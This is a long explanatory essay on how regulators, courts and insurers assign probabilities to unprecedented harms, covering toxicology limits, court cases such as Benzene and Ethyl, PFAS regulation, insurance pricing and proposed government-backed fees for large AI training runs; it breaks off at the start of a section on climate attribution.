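A daily dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight is 7 milligrams for an adult weighing 70 kilograms. Regulators often divide the dose again if the study was short or if nobody has tested for effects on pregnancy. The result is a dose they expect to be safe. It is not a probability, and it can't be used to estimate how many people would fall ill at twice the dose.

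The starting dose depends on how sensitive the study was. If none of 50 animals shows an effect, the rule of three excludes only rates above about 6%. Smaller studies miss more effects, so they tend to make higher doses look safe, which rewards companies for weak tests. Many regulators now prefer to fit a curve to the results at every dose, estimate the dose that harms a chosen share of the animals, often 10%, and use the lower end of that estimate's uncertainty range. With this method, a weak study usually leads to a stricter limit.

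The factors of 10 are conventions. The true difference between species can be larger, or people can be less sensitive than the test animals. Thalidomide, a sedative of the late 1950s, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies at doses that did little visible harm to rat offspring. Saccharin, a sweetener, gave male rats bladder cancer through a process that does not occur in people, and American products containing it carried a cancer warning for more than twenty years.

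For many carcinogens, regulators assume that no dose is completely safe, because damage to a single cell might start a tumour. They draw a straight line from the lowest dose with a measurable effect down to zero. If 10 mg/kg/day causes tumours in an extra 10% of animals, the estimated extra risk at 0.001 mg/kg/day is 1 in 100,000.

No practical experiment could check that figure. In the 1970s US government scientists used about 24,000 mice just to study effects of around 1%. The chemical they tested increased liver tumours roughly in proportion to the dose, but bladder tumours in the same mice hardly increased at low doses and then rose steeply. A straight line drawn from the high-dose results would have been about right for liver tumours but would have greatly overestimated bladder tumours at low doses.

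Sometimes there are no animal tests either. US law requires a company to notify EPA before making a new chemical, but does not generally require toxicity tests first, so EPA often infers a chemical's toxicity from similar molecules. This is the reference class problem again, because molecules that look alike can behave very differently in the body. Methanol has one fewer carbon atom than ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, but the body turns methanol into formic acid, which can cause blindness.

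Regulators usually choose a cautious value at each step in setting a limit. Industry critics correctly object that the caution multiplies, so nobody can say how cautious the final limit is. But caution at these steps doesn't protect anyone from an effect that researchers never tested for.

### How much risk justifies a rule

In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The law let the agency restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm. Proof was hard to find because people also took in lead from food, water and paint. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the manufacturers, but the full court threw out that ruling and reheard the case (*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1976).

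The full court upheld the rule five to four. According to the summary in OpenJurist's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, EPA could assess the risk of harm and, if the risk was significant, act to prevent the harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that danger combines probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can justify a rule, as can a greater risk of a lesser harm.

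Over the next four years, lead use in American petrol fell by about half, and the average blood lead level fell by more than a third. This was strong evidence for the link between the two, which the manufacturers had disputed. If the first panel's ruling had stood, EPA would have had to wait for better proof while children continued to breathe lead from petrol.

The Supreme Court was less permissive in the *Benzene* case of 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, had cut the limit for benzene in air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene was known to cause leukaemia, but the evidence came mostly from workers who had breathed far more than 10 parts per million. Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980) describes the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million as "sketchy at best". OSHA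 had not estimated the risk at that level. It followed a general policy of assuming that carcinogens have no safe dose and setting the lowest limit industry could achieve.

The Court struck the rule down. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, reasoned that a workplace is unsafe only if it poses a "significant risk", and that OSHA had to show that such a risk more likely than not existed. He wrote that the risk would clearly not be significant if a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing fatal cancer, but that a reasonable person might well call it significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

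The risks in the two examples differ less than they seem to, because one is for a single drink and the other is for regular exposure. Someone who drinks four glasses of water a day for 70 years has about 100,000 drinks. If each carries a one-in-a-billion risk, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the risk that Stevens thought might be significant. To interpret a probability, a regulator needs to know what period or how much exposure it covers.

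Stevens did not require scientific certainty, and he allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions as long as reputable science supported them. In 1987 OSHA issued the 1-part-per-million limit again, this time with numerical risk estimates. Extrapolating from leukaemia deaths among workers who made rubber film, it estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working lifetime would cause 95 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 at 1 part per million.

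By OSHA's estimate, the old limit therefore carried 95 times the risk in Stevens's second example. The Court's demand for an estimate was reasonable, because nobody could otherwise tell a deadly exposure from a trivial one. But it left workers under the old limit for seven more years, until OSHA adopted the limit it had first proposed.

### The precautionary principle

The European Union's treaties base its environmental policy on the precautionary principle but do not define the principle. In guidance from 2000, the European Commission described it as a reason to act when a preliminary assessment gives reasonable grounds for concern but the evidence is too uncertain to establish the risk. The Commission said that any measures should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and be open to revision as the science improves.

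In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), Pfizer challenged an EU ban on feeding farm animals an antibiotic to make them grow faster. The EU feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people, though nobody had proved that this antibiotic was causing it. The court upheld the ban. It held that the EU did not have to wait for proof but could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Before acting, the EU needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. Unlike OSHA after *Benzene*, it did not have to show that the risk was probably significant.

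EU chemicals law also shifts the job of producing evidence to companies. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register safety information before selling it. In the United States, missing information worked in the company's favour for decades, because EPA needed evidence of risk to delay a new chemical. Since 2016 EPA has had to decide on each new chemical's safety before it goes on sale, though it often still does so without tests.

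The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that if the precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids every option, including doing nothing. After Fukushima, Germany closed nuclear power stations for safety and burned more coal than it otherwise would have, and coal smoke kills people every year. Sunstein's objection defeats this strong form of the principle but has much less force against the European Commission's version, under which regulators are supposed to compare the risks of acting and not acting.

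Critics also complain that precaution leads to needless bans. Hansen and Tickner, in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), examined 88 cases that critics had called regulatory false alarms and judged that only four really were. This is useful evidence that critics exaggerate, but it does not show what share of all warnings are false alarms, because critics chose the cases and most warnings never lead to a rule.

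### What judges leave to the experts

US courts usually do not replace an agency's scientific prediction with their own. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), environmentalists challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation after the site was sealed. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption. The Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere, and the Court held that a court reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science should be "at its most deferential".

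A court that defers to an agency therefore upholds whichever prediction the agency makes, and here the agency predicted zero. The United States still has no permanent repository for waste from commercial reactors, so that prediction remains untested.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the forty-year-old rule that judges must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. Suppose EPA estimates that a chemical will kill 1 person in 10,000 and concludes that it "endangers" the public. A court should still defer to EPA on the estimate, but it will decide for itself whether "endangers" covers a risk of that size, unless Congress left that choice to the agency.

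The judges in *Ethyl* deferred heavily to EPA's reading of "will endanger", so that part of their reasoning is now out of date. The result is less open to challenge, because in 1977 Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. Courts have also continued to uphold rules based on scientific predictions. In June 2026 the appeals court in Washington kept a stricter soot limit that the Trump administration had asked it to remove, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*.

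### New limits on what US agencies may infer

President Trump's May 2025 executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science" requires agencies to use science that is reproducible and falsifiable, with its uncertainty stated openly. They should not rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise relevant to the decision. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter objecting that the order puts political appointees in charge of enforcing these standards.

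Some of the requirements work well for estimates of unprecedented harm. Nobody can reproduce a first accident, but an agency can publish its model so that others can rerun it. The instruction about unlikely scenarios is harder to defend, because it is based on probability alone, without regard to severity. A dam with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing this year is highly unlikely to fail, but engineers should still plan for the flood that a failure would cause.

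The largest recent change came in February 2026, when EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. It also repealed the limits on vehicle emissions that it had based on this "endangerment finding". The appeals court in Washington had rejected challenges to the finding in 2012 and 2023, as Mondaq's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation After EPA's Repeal* recounts.

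When EPA proposed the repeal in 2025, it argued partly that climate science was too uncertain, citing a report by five scientists recruited by the Department of Energy. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law requiring advisory groups to hold open meetings and have balanced membership, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. EPA dropped the scientific argument from the final rule and relied mainly on legal ones. It now reads the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution that causes local or regional harm, and says that limits on vehicle emissions would be costly and futile.

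*Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) points out that the repeal still depends on the scientific conclusion that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter. EPA reached that conclusion by considering those vehicles separately from every other source. The same approach could justify ignoring any large problem with many causes. If a hundred factories each contributed 1% of a deadly smog, a regulator who examined them one at a time would never find one worth regulating. The judges in Hamm rejected a similar argument from RWE, and in 2007 the US Supreme Court called American vehicles' contribution to greenhouse gases "meaningful".

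*Loper Bright* may help either side. EPA cites it to support its narrower reading of the law, but judges no longer have to defer to that reading. If they agree with EPA that the law gives the agency no power over these gases, a future administration could not restore the limits without Congress.

EPA's repeal of the 2009 endangerment finding took effect on 20 April (Chemnick, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*, 2026). States, cities, health groups and others have asked the appeals court in Washington to overturn it. Some have also asked EPA to reconsider, because it added new technical analysis after public comment closed. A request to delay the court case followed (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). In mid-August the court still had no timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding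 Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation.

The government has also taken an awkward position in another case. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that the Justice Department, seeking to stop a local lawsuit against oil companies, told the Supreme Court that the Clean Air Act makes EPA the country's main regulator of greenhouse gases. This contradicts EPA's argument for the repeal, which is that the Act gives it no such role.

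### PFAS: a warning kept inside the company

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that barely break down in nature. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam. One of them, PFOA, is also called C8 because it has eight carbon atoms. The chemical company DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia.

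By the early 1960s, DuPont's toxicologists had linked chemicals like PFOA to enlarged livers in rats. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye defects in the young of exposed rats. DuPont then looked at seven births to women who had worked with PFOA and found two babies with eye defects. About 3% of all babies have a major birth defect, so the chance of two or more in seven births is about 1.7%, and for eye defects alone it is far lower. But seven births are very few, and DuPont had checked them because of the rat results. The finding justified a proper study, which EPA could have demanded if it had known.

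DuPont moved women away from the work but did not give EPA its evidence that PFOA passed from mother to fetus. By 1984 it knew that PFOA was in local tap water. In 2005 it agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA's claims that it had illegally withheld information, but did not admit doing so.

The best evidence came from a lawsuit that residents filed against DuPont in 2001. In the 2004 settlement, the two sides agreed to let three independent epidemiologists, who became known as the C8 Science Panel, decide which diseases PFOA could cause. About 69,000 people gave medical histories, and most gave blood. The panel had to say for each disease whether a link with PFOA was more likely than not.

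In 2011 and 2012 the panel reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and pregnancy-induced high blood pressure. It found no probable link with birth defects, which had caused the alarm in 1981. The early warning was right that PFOA was dangerous but apparently wrong about the kind of harm.

Both sides considered the panel's findings credible because they had agreed on the experts and the question before anyone knew the answer. Under the settlement, DuPont could not dispute that PFOA can cause the six conditions, and residents could not sue over the conditions for which the panel had found no link. In 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off paid $671 million to settle about 3,500 claims.

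The US did not set national limits on PFAS in drinking water until 2024. The table compares the US limits, taken from *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026), with the EU's.

| Chemicals | Limit, parts per trillion | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US: PFOA and PFOS | 4 each | EPA proposes to delay compliance from 2029 to 2031 |
| US: PFHxS, PFNA and GenX | 10 each, plus a rule for mixtures | EPA proposes to repeal |
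| EU: sum of 20 PFAS | 100 | Applies since January 2026 |

(EU countries may instead limit all PFAS together to 500 parts per trillion.)

EPA's health goal for PFOA and PFOS is zero because the agency considers both likely to cause cancer. Its limit is 4 parts per trillion, about the lowest level that laboratories can measure reliably. OSHA lost in court in 1980 with similar reasoning, but EPA's legal position is stronger because the drinking-water law expressly requires it to set limits as close to the health goal as is feasible.

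GenX, which replaced PFOA in making Teflon, has a much shorter human record. EPA started from a dose linked to liver damage in mice, converted it to a human dose of 0.01 mg/kg/day, and divided that by 3,000 to get a safe daily dose. A factor of 30 covered differences between species and between people. The remaining factor of 100 accounted for short studies and the lack of important tests. Better studies could therefore justify a much looser limit or confirm that the caution was needed.

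In 2025 EPA asked the appeals court in Washington to strike down the rules for four of the six chemicals on procedural grounds, saying it had not followed the requirements for public comment. The court refused to do so without a full hearing, and heard arguments on 18 September 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. Neither of the proposals in the table was final by 21 November. In September EPA also withdrew guidance on keeping PFAS out of drinking water, according to SEJ's *EPA Withdraws Guidance Preventing PFAS From Entering Drinking Water* (2026).

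The same court has upheld a separate rule that makes it easier to charge polluters for cleaning up PFOA and PFOS. Quinn (2026), in *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA’s PFAS hazardous designation*, reports that waste companies and others had accused EPA of exceeding its powers. The law behind the rule covers substances that "may present substantial danger", so EPA did not have to prove that anyone had been hurt.

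The EU's limit is looser than the American one when PFOA is the only PFAS present, since water with 50 parts per trillion of it would pass. But the EU's approach is broader. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting almost the entire PFAS family, about 10,000 chemicals, with exceptions for some uses, and the EU's chemicals agency has been assessing the plan. Most of these chemicals have never had a full toxicity study. The main argument for treating them alike is that they or their breakdown products persist for so long that a mistake would be nearly impossible to reverse. Manufacturers reply that some, such as the solid plastics in medical implants, behave nothing like PFOA.

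### Why courts ask whether the risk doubled

The C8 panel's work settled general causation, the question of whether a substance can cause a kind of harm. Someone who sues over an illness must also show that the substance caused their own case. Doctors can rarely tell from a tumour what caused it, so courts often use the relative risk (RR), the probability of the disease among exposed people divided by its probability among similar unexposed people.

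Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 unexposed people develop a cancer, and 30 in every 10,000 exposed people do. The RR is 3. Of the 30 exposed people with the cancer, 20 are more than one would expect without the exposure, so the excess fraction is two-thirds. In general:

excess fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

The fraction of cases among exposed people that is attributable to the exposure exceeds one half when the relative risk exceeds 2. Many US courts therefore reason that an exposure probably caused a claimant's disease only if it more than doubled the risk. The families in *Daubert*, a case about a morning-sickness drug, lost when it returned to the appeals court in 1995, partly because their experts could not show a doubling.

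The rule protects defendants from claims based on weak studies. A relative risk of 1.3 can easily arise because exposed people smoke more or are older, while a relative risk of 3 is harder to explain this way. But the calculation uses the excess fraction as the probability that the exposure caused a given case, and the two can differ.

The excess fraction can understate how many people an exposure harmed if it makes people ill earlier. Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 unexposed people get a disease by the age of 70, compared with 150 in every 10,000 exposed people. The relative risk is 1.5 and the excess fraction is one-third, which is below one-half, so every claimant loses. Now suppose the exposure also brought on the disease ten years early in 50 of the 100 exposed people who would have had it anyway. It then harmed 100 of the 150, or two-thirds, but nobody could tell this from the number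 of cases by age 70.

An RR is also an average over people with different doses, ages and other risks. Barry, Winquist and Steenland (2013), in *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) Exposures and Incident Cancers among Adults Living Near a Chemical Plant*, found an RR for kidney cancer of 1.58 in the most exposed quarter of people compared with the least exposed quarter, which gives an excess fraction of 37%. On that figure alone, a strict doubling rule would have defeated a typical kidney-cancer claim even in the most exposed quarter. But in 2015 a jury awarded $1.6 million to Carla Bartlett, a resident with kidney cancer, after hearing her own medical history and rejecting DuPont's argument that obesity caused her cancer.

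The rule also gives companies odd incentives. A company whose chemical has an RR of 1.9 pays nothing, although the chemical may have caused 47% of the cases among exposed people. At an RR of 2.1, the figure is 52%, and the company may have to pay for all of them. Some scholars would instead have the company pay each claimant a share of the damages equal to the excess fraction. This would bring the total closer to the harm done, but it would also compensate many people whom the chemical did not harm.

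A new chemical has no relative risk estimate, because nobody has yet studied exposed people. A court may also reject animal tests that a regulator would accept. In *General Electric v. Joiner*, the judges rejected an expert opinion about an electrician's lung cancer that relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. A company that sells a harmful new chemical may therefore face little risk of paying damages until many people are ill and someone has counted them, which can take decades for a slow-developing cancer.

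## How insurers price or refuse a risk without loss history

Unlike a court, which has to rule on the case before it, an insurer can refuse a risk. If it accepts the risk and charges too little, it loses its own money, so insurers have a better reason than most to get probabilities right. But a premium reflects much more than the probability of a loss, so it is hard to tell from the price how likely the insurer thinks the loss is.

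### What goes into a premium

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 homes, each with a 1% chance this year of a fire that costs $100,000. The expected claim is $1,000 per home, which insurers call the pure premium. The customer also pays for the insurer's expenses and profit, plus an extra charge, or load, that reflects how much claims vary from year to year.

Insurers hold capital so that they can pay claims in bad years. EU rules, for example, require enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. Investors supply this capital, and customers pay for the return investors want on it. Suppose that return is 8% a year. If the fires are independent, a 1-in-200 year has about 19 of them, or $1.9 million in claims. Pure premiums provide $1 million, so the insurer needs another $0.9 million in capital, which costs $72 per home each year.

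If the risk were instead a flood with a 1% chance of damaging every home at once, the pure premium would still be $1,000, but the insurer would need $99 million in capital, which would cost $7,920 per home. Not knowing the probability is a much smaller problem. If the fires are independent but their probability is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%, capital costs only $148 per home.

| 1,000 homes, $100,000 loss each | Expected claims | Claims in a 1-in-200 year | Premium per home, before expenses and profit |
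|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fires, 1% | $1 million | $1.9 million | $1,072 |
| Independent fires, 0.5% or 2% | $1.25 million | $3.1 million | $1,398 |
| One flood hits every home, 1% | $1 million | $100 million | $8,920 |

The insurer can also learn the probability of independent fires quickly. It should expect about 5 claims in the first year if the probability is 0.5% and about 20 if it is 2%. But it learns almost nothing about the probability of a flood from a year without one.

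Competition gives insurers another reason to charge more when they are unsure. Customers tend to choose the cheapest insurer, which is often the one that has most underestimated the risk. If a $100,000 loss has a true probability of 1% and insurers' estimates range from 0.5% to 2%, the cheapest insurer may charge $500 to cover an expected loss of $1,000. This problem is called the winner's curse. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) suggests that insurers add a charge for uncertainty partly to avoid it.

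### Catastrophe models

Until the early 1990s, most insurers priced hurricanes much as they priced house fires, by estimating the risk from past claims. But since the 1960s few severe hurricanes had hit Florida and many people had moved to its coast, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. In August 1992 Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami and caused about $15 billion in insured losses, and several insurers failed. Within hours of landfall, a small modelling firm called AIR had estimated that losses could exceed $13 billion, but many insurers did not believe it.

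After Andrew, insurers adopted catastrophe models like AIR's, which have four parts:

- **Hazard:** thousands of simulated years of storms, based on weather records and the physics of how storms move and weaken.
- **Exposure:** a list of the insured buildings, with their locations, values and types of construction.
- **Vulnerability:** estimates of how much damage a given wind speed does to each type of building.
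- **Loss:** what the insurer would owe after applying each policy's deductible and limit.

The average loss over all the simulated years is the pure premium. In 10,000 simulated years, the 50th-largest annual loss is the 1-in-200-year loss, which the insurer can use to decide how much capital to hold.

A model can estimate the probability of a disaster that a town has never had, because storms and damaged roofs elsewhere provide evidence for each part of the calculation. Engineers can check the vulnerability estimate even if nobody can check the final probability. The main danger is omitting a source of loss. In 2005, the models badly underestimated the losses from Hurricane Katrina, partly because they did not properly account for the failure of New Orleans's levees.

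Terrorism was harder to model. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any previous event. Modelling firms then adapted their hurricane methods to terrorism. Engineers could calculate what a truck bomb would do to a particular street, and an insurer could add up how much property it covered there. But attackers choose their targets and change their plans when defences improve, so the firms relied on security experts' judgement of how often attacks would happen. Trout reports that underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and at what price, are very unsure of these models but think them better than nothing.

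Trout concludes from insurers' record that they price identified dangers fairly well but fail badly with those they have not considered. In 2017, for example, the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but cyber insurers' claims that year came to only about a third of their premiums. This is weaker evidence of good forecasting than it looks, because cyber policies contain many exclusions and limits, and an insurer with a low enough limit can survive a badly wrong probability estimate.

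### What insurers charge when experts are unsure or disagree

In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues asked 80 people who worked for US insurers, about two-thirds of them actuaries, to price a hypothetical risk. In the scenario, their company insured 1,000 homes, and a disaster would cost it $100,000 per severely damaged home. Two modelling firms had estimated the annual probability of that damage. In one version, both firms said 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, which the researchers call imprecise ambiguity. In the third, one firm confidently said 0.5% and the other confidently said 2%, which they call conflict ambiguity.

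Each participant priced a fire, a flood and a hurricane, with a different version for each. The researchers asked for pure premiums, leaving out administrative and capital costs. The table shows the averages for one-year contracts. (They are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers.)

| Hazard | Both say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
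| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Participants charged 25% more when given the range than when given the agreed figure, and 30% more when the firms disagreed. Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers are averse to ambiguity.

A higher expected loss is a simpler explanation for much of the increase. If each firm is equally likely to be right, the probability of a loss is the average of 0.5% and 2%, which is 1.25%. The pure premium is then $1,250, so an insurer with no aversion to ambiguity should charge 25% more than for an agreed 1%. For the agreed 1%, participants charged $1,281 on an expected loss of $1,000, a load of about 28%. The same load on $1,250 would give $1,601, slightly more than they charged for the range and about 4% less than they charged for conflict.

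Other measures are more consistent with aversion to ambiguity. The median premium rose from $1,000 for the agreed figure to $1,500 for the range and $1,925 for conflict, both well above $1,250. When Cabantous and colleagues subtracted the expected loss from each premium, using $1,250 for the ambiguous cases, participants still charged significantly more for ambiguity on one-year contracts, but not on 20-year ones. An insurer who always added the same percentage to the expected loss would also show such a gap. Some insurers probably do charge extra for ambiguity, but the 25% to 30% markup greatly overstates how much extra the average insurer charges.

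The evidence that insurers dislike conflicting estimates more than imprecise ones is weaker still. When estimates conflicted, insurers charged 8.5% more for flood cover and 13.9% more for hurricane cover than when they were given a range, but 8.3% less for fire cover. Only the fire difference was statistically significant, and barely so.

Participants also said whom or what they blamed. For fires, all participants thought both firms were competent when the firms agreed on 1%, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. The share who thought at least one firm had done its work badly rose from 15% to 44%. When the firms agreed on a range, participants were more likely to blame the difficulty of the task. Yet participants charged less to cover a fire when the firms disagreed than when the firms agreed on a range, so distrust of the experts did not lead to a higher price.

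With floods and hurricanes, disagreement between the firms did not significantly damage their reputation. About half the participants found it unusual for two firms to agree on exactly 1% for a hurricane, while about a third found it unusual for them to agree on a range. Each of these groups had fewer than 30 people, so the percentages are rough. But they suggest that an expert who gives insurers a precise probability for a poorly understood harm may seem less credible than one who gives a range.

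### Government backstops

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s without affordable insurance, which insurers would not provide on their own. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to solve this problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's three layers. Private insurers pay about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, and the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion. The industry's liability ends there. Any further damage falls to the government, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

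The Act let insurers set a price without settling how likely a meltdown was, because they could lose only the first layer. They formed a pool whose engineers inspect each plant and can raise its premium. Trout cites a 1981 analysis which found that premiums implied about one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government study had estimated one in every 20,000 years, and a later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the insurers may have thought the risk was lower than their premiums implied, since premiums also include loads, which are charges added to the expected loss. Their figure may have been more accurate partly because those loads included a charge for uncertainty.

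The effect on safety is mixed. A cap on liability gives operators less reason to prevent the worst accidents. But every operator must contribute after a large accident at anyone's plant, so they all have a reason to press careless operators to improve. The government's fees did little for safety because it based them on each plant's maximum power output. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that such fees could not have encouraged operators to take more care once they had designed the plant.

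After the 2001 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. The price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Some construction projects stopped because developers could not buy the insurance their lenders required. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) required insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and in return the government promised to pay most of an insurer's losses above a deductible.

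TRIA brought insurers back to the terrorism market, but the government charges them nothing in advance for its protection. Premiums can therefore stay below the full expected cost of a large attack, which gives building owners less reason to spend on security. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears the loss.

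### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurers wrote most of their standard policies without AI in mind. If a company's chatbot defames someone, its general liability policy may pay because nothing in it excludes the claim. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. A second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to harm from a company's products and finished work.

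Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, according to a lawyer cited in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). But an insurer that files an exclusion does not have to use it, and nobody will know how many insurers have adopted the exclusions until enough policies come up for renewal.

One reason for the exclusions is that losses can be correlated. Lyons gives the example of an AI inspection system that passes an entire run of defective products, turning one error into thousands of claims. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a flaw in one model could affect a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Although they want the AI insurance market to grow, and several of them work for a company that insures AI, they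 recommend that insurers exclude failures of these underlying models for now.

An exclusion is poor evidence that a harm is likely. The economist Baruch Berliner's 1982 criteria for insurability, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts to AI, include the randomness of losses, the largest possible loss and how much the customer knows that the insurer does not. They do not require the harm to be unlikely. Car crashes are common and easy to insure, while ordinary home policies have long excluded nuclear accidents, which are very rare. Free cover is equally poor evidence that a harm is unlikely, since insurers commonly covered terrorism at no extra charge before the September 11 attacks in 2001.

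Some insurers sell specialist AI cover. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered policies that pay when an AI system performs worse than its maker promised, and in 2025 Armilla began selling similar cover through Lloyd's of London. Trout and colleagues propose using tests in place of loss history. For example, if a customer-service system gives a costly wrong answer in 3 of 1,000 realistic tests, each error costs $200, and the system handles 100,000 conversations a year, the expected annual loss is $60,000. This method works for frequent, modest errors but gives no useful price for a catastrophe that has never appeared in a test.

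The price of catastrophe cover also reveals little about probability. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell a leading AI developer up to a few hundred million dollars of such cover, at 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year. That does not mean they put the chance of a catastrophe at 6% to 10%. If an insurer backs the whole limit with capital that costs 8% a year, and p is the probability that it has to pay in full, the price as a share of the limit is:

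p + 0.08 × (1 − p)

A tenfold drop in the probability, from 1% to 0.1%, lowers the price only from 8.9% to 8.1% of the limit.

It is therefore plausible that insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, whatever its probability, as the prospectus cited in the San Francisco complaint warns. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover and that all US property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital.

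### A state scheme priced by survey

For disasters too large to insure privately, Trout proposes that the US government promise to cover the damage and charge AI developers for the promise. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. If the experts put the chance that a training run would cause a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, for example, the fee might be $100 million. The money would help fund safety research.

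Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. To counter this, Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts put the risk above 1 in 1,000 when the group had predicted that only 15% would, the experts in that 30% earn a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so each expects their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. Each expert can therefore expect to earn the most by answering honestly, provided that most of the others do too.

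But if the experts have little evidence, paying them to be honest will only produce an accurate record of poorly supported credences. The government would also have to choose how to combine them. Suppose half the experts put the probability of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 100 and half put it at 1 in a million. The arithmetic mean gives a fee of about $5 billion, and the geometric mean gives $100 million. The choice of mean changes the fee fiftyfold here, whereas it changed the expected loss by only 25% in the experiment by Cabantous and colleagues.

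Trout acknowledges that developers could collude and proposes heavy fines, rewards for whistleblowers and a large majority of independent experts. A developer's answers would not count towards its own fee. He would also bar participants from surveying experts shortly before the official survey, because the method depends on participants not knowing each other's views. That would be hard to arrange in a field where experts often publish their estimates.

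*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the broader objection that, under state-backed compensation for AI harms, the public bears the losses while companies keep the profits. Trout's fees are meant to answer this objection, but if they are too low, the scheme becomes a subsidy like TRIA.

After human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate, and Trout accepts that the fee would in effect be a tax on dangerous training. A tax can discourage a harmful activity without an exact probability, but the estimate behind it must be able to withstand a legal challenge, because a developer facing a $5 billion bill would have a strong reason to bring one.

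## How climate science assigns probabilities to unprecedented weather

In January 2003, as the Thames rose towards his kitchen door in Oxford, physicist Myles Allen asked in the journal *Nature* whether people could ever sue for damage to the climate. Floods happened before anyone burned coal, so nobody could prove that emissions had caused this one. Allen suggested estimating how much emissions had raised the probability of a flood, and making emitters pay a matching share of the damage. Climate scientists have since developed his idea into the field of event attribution.

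### How event attribution works

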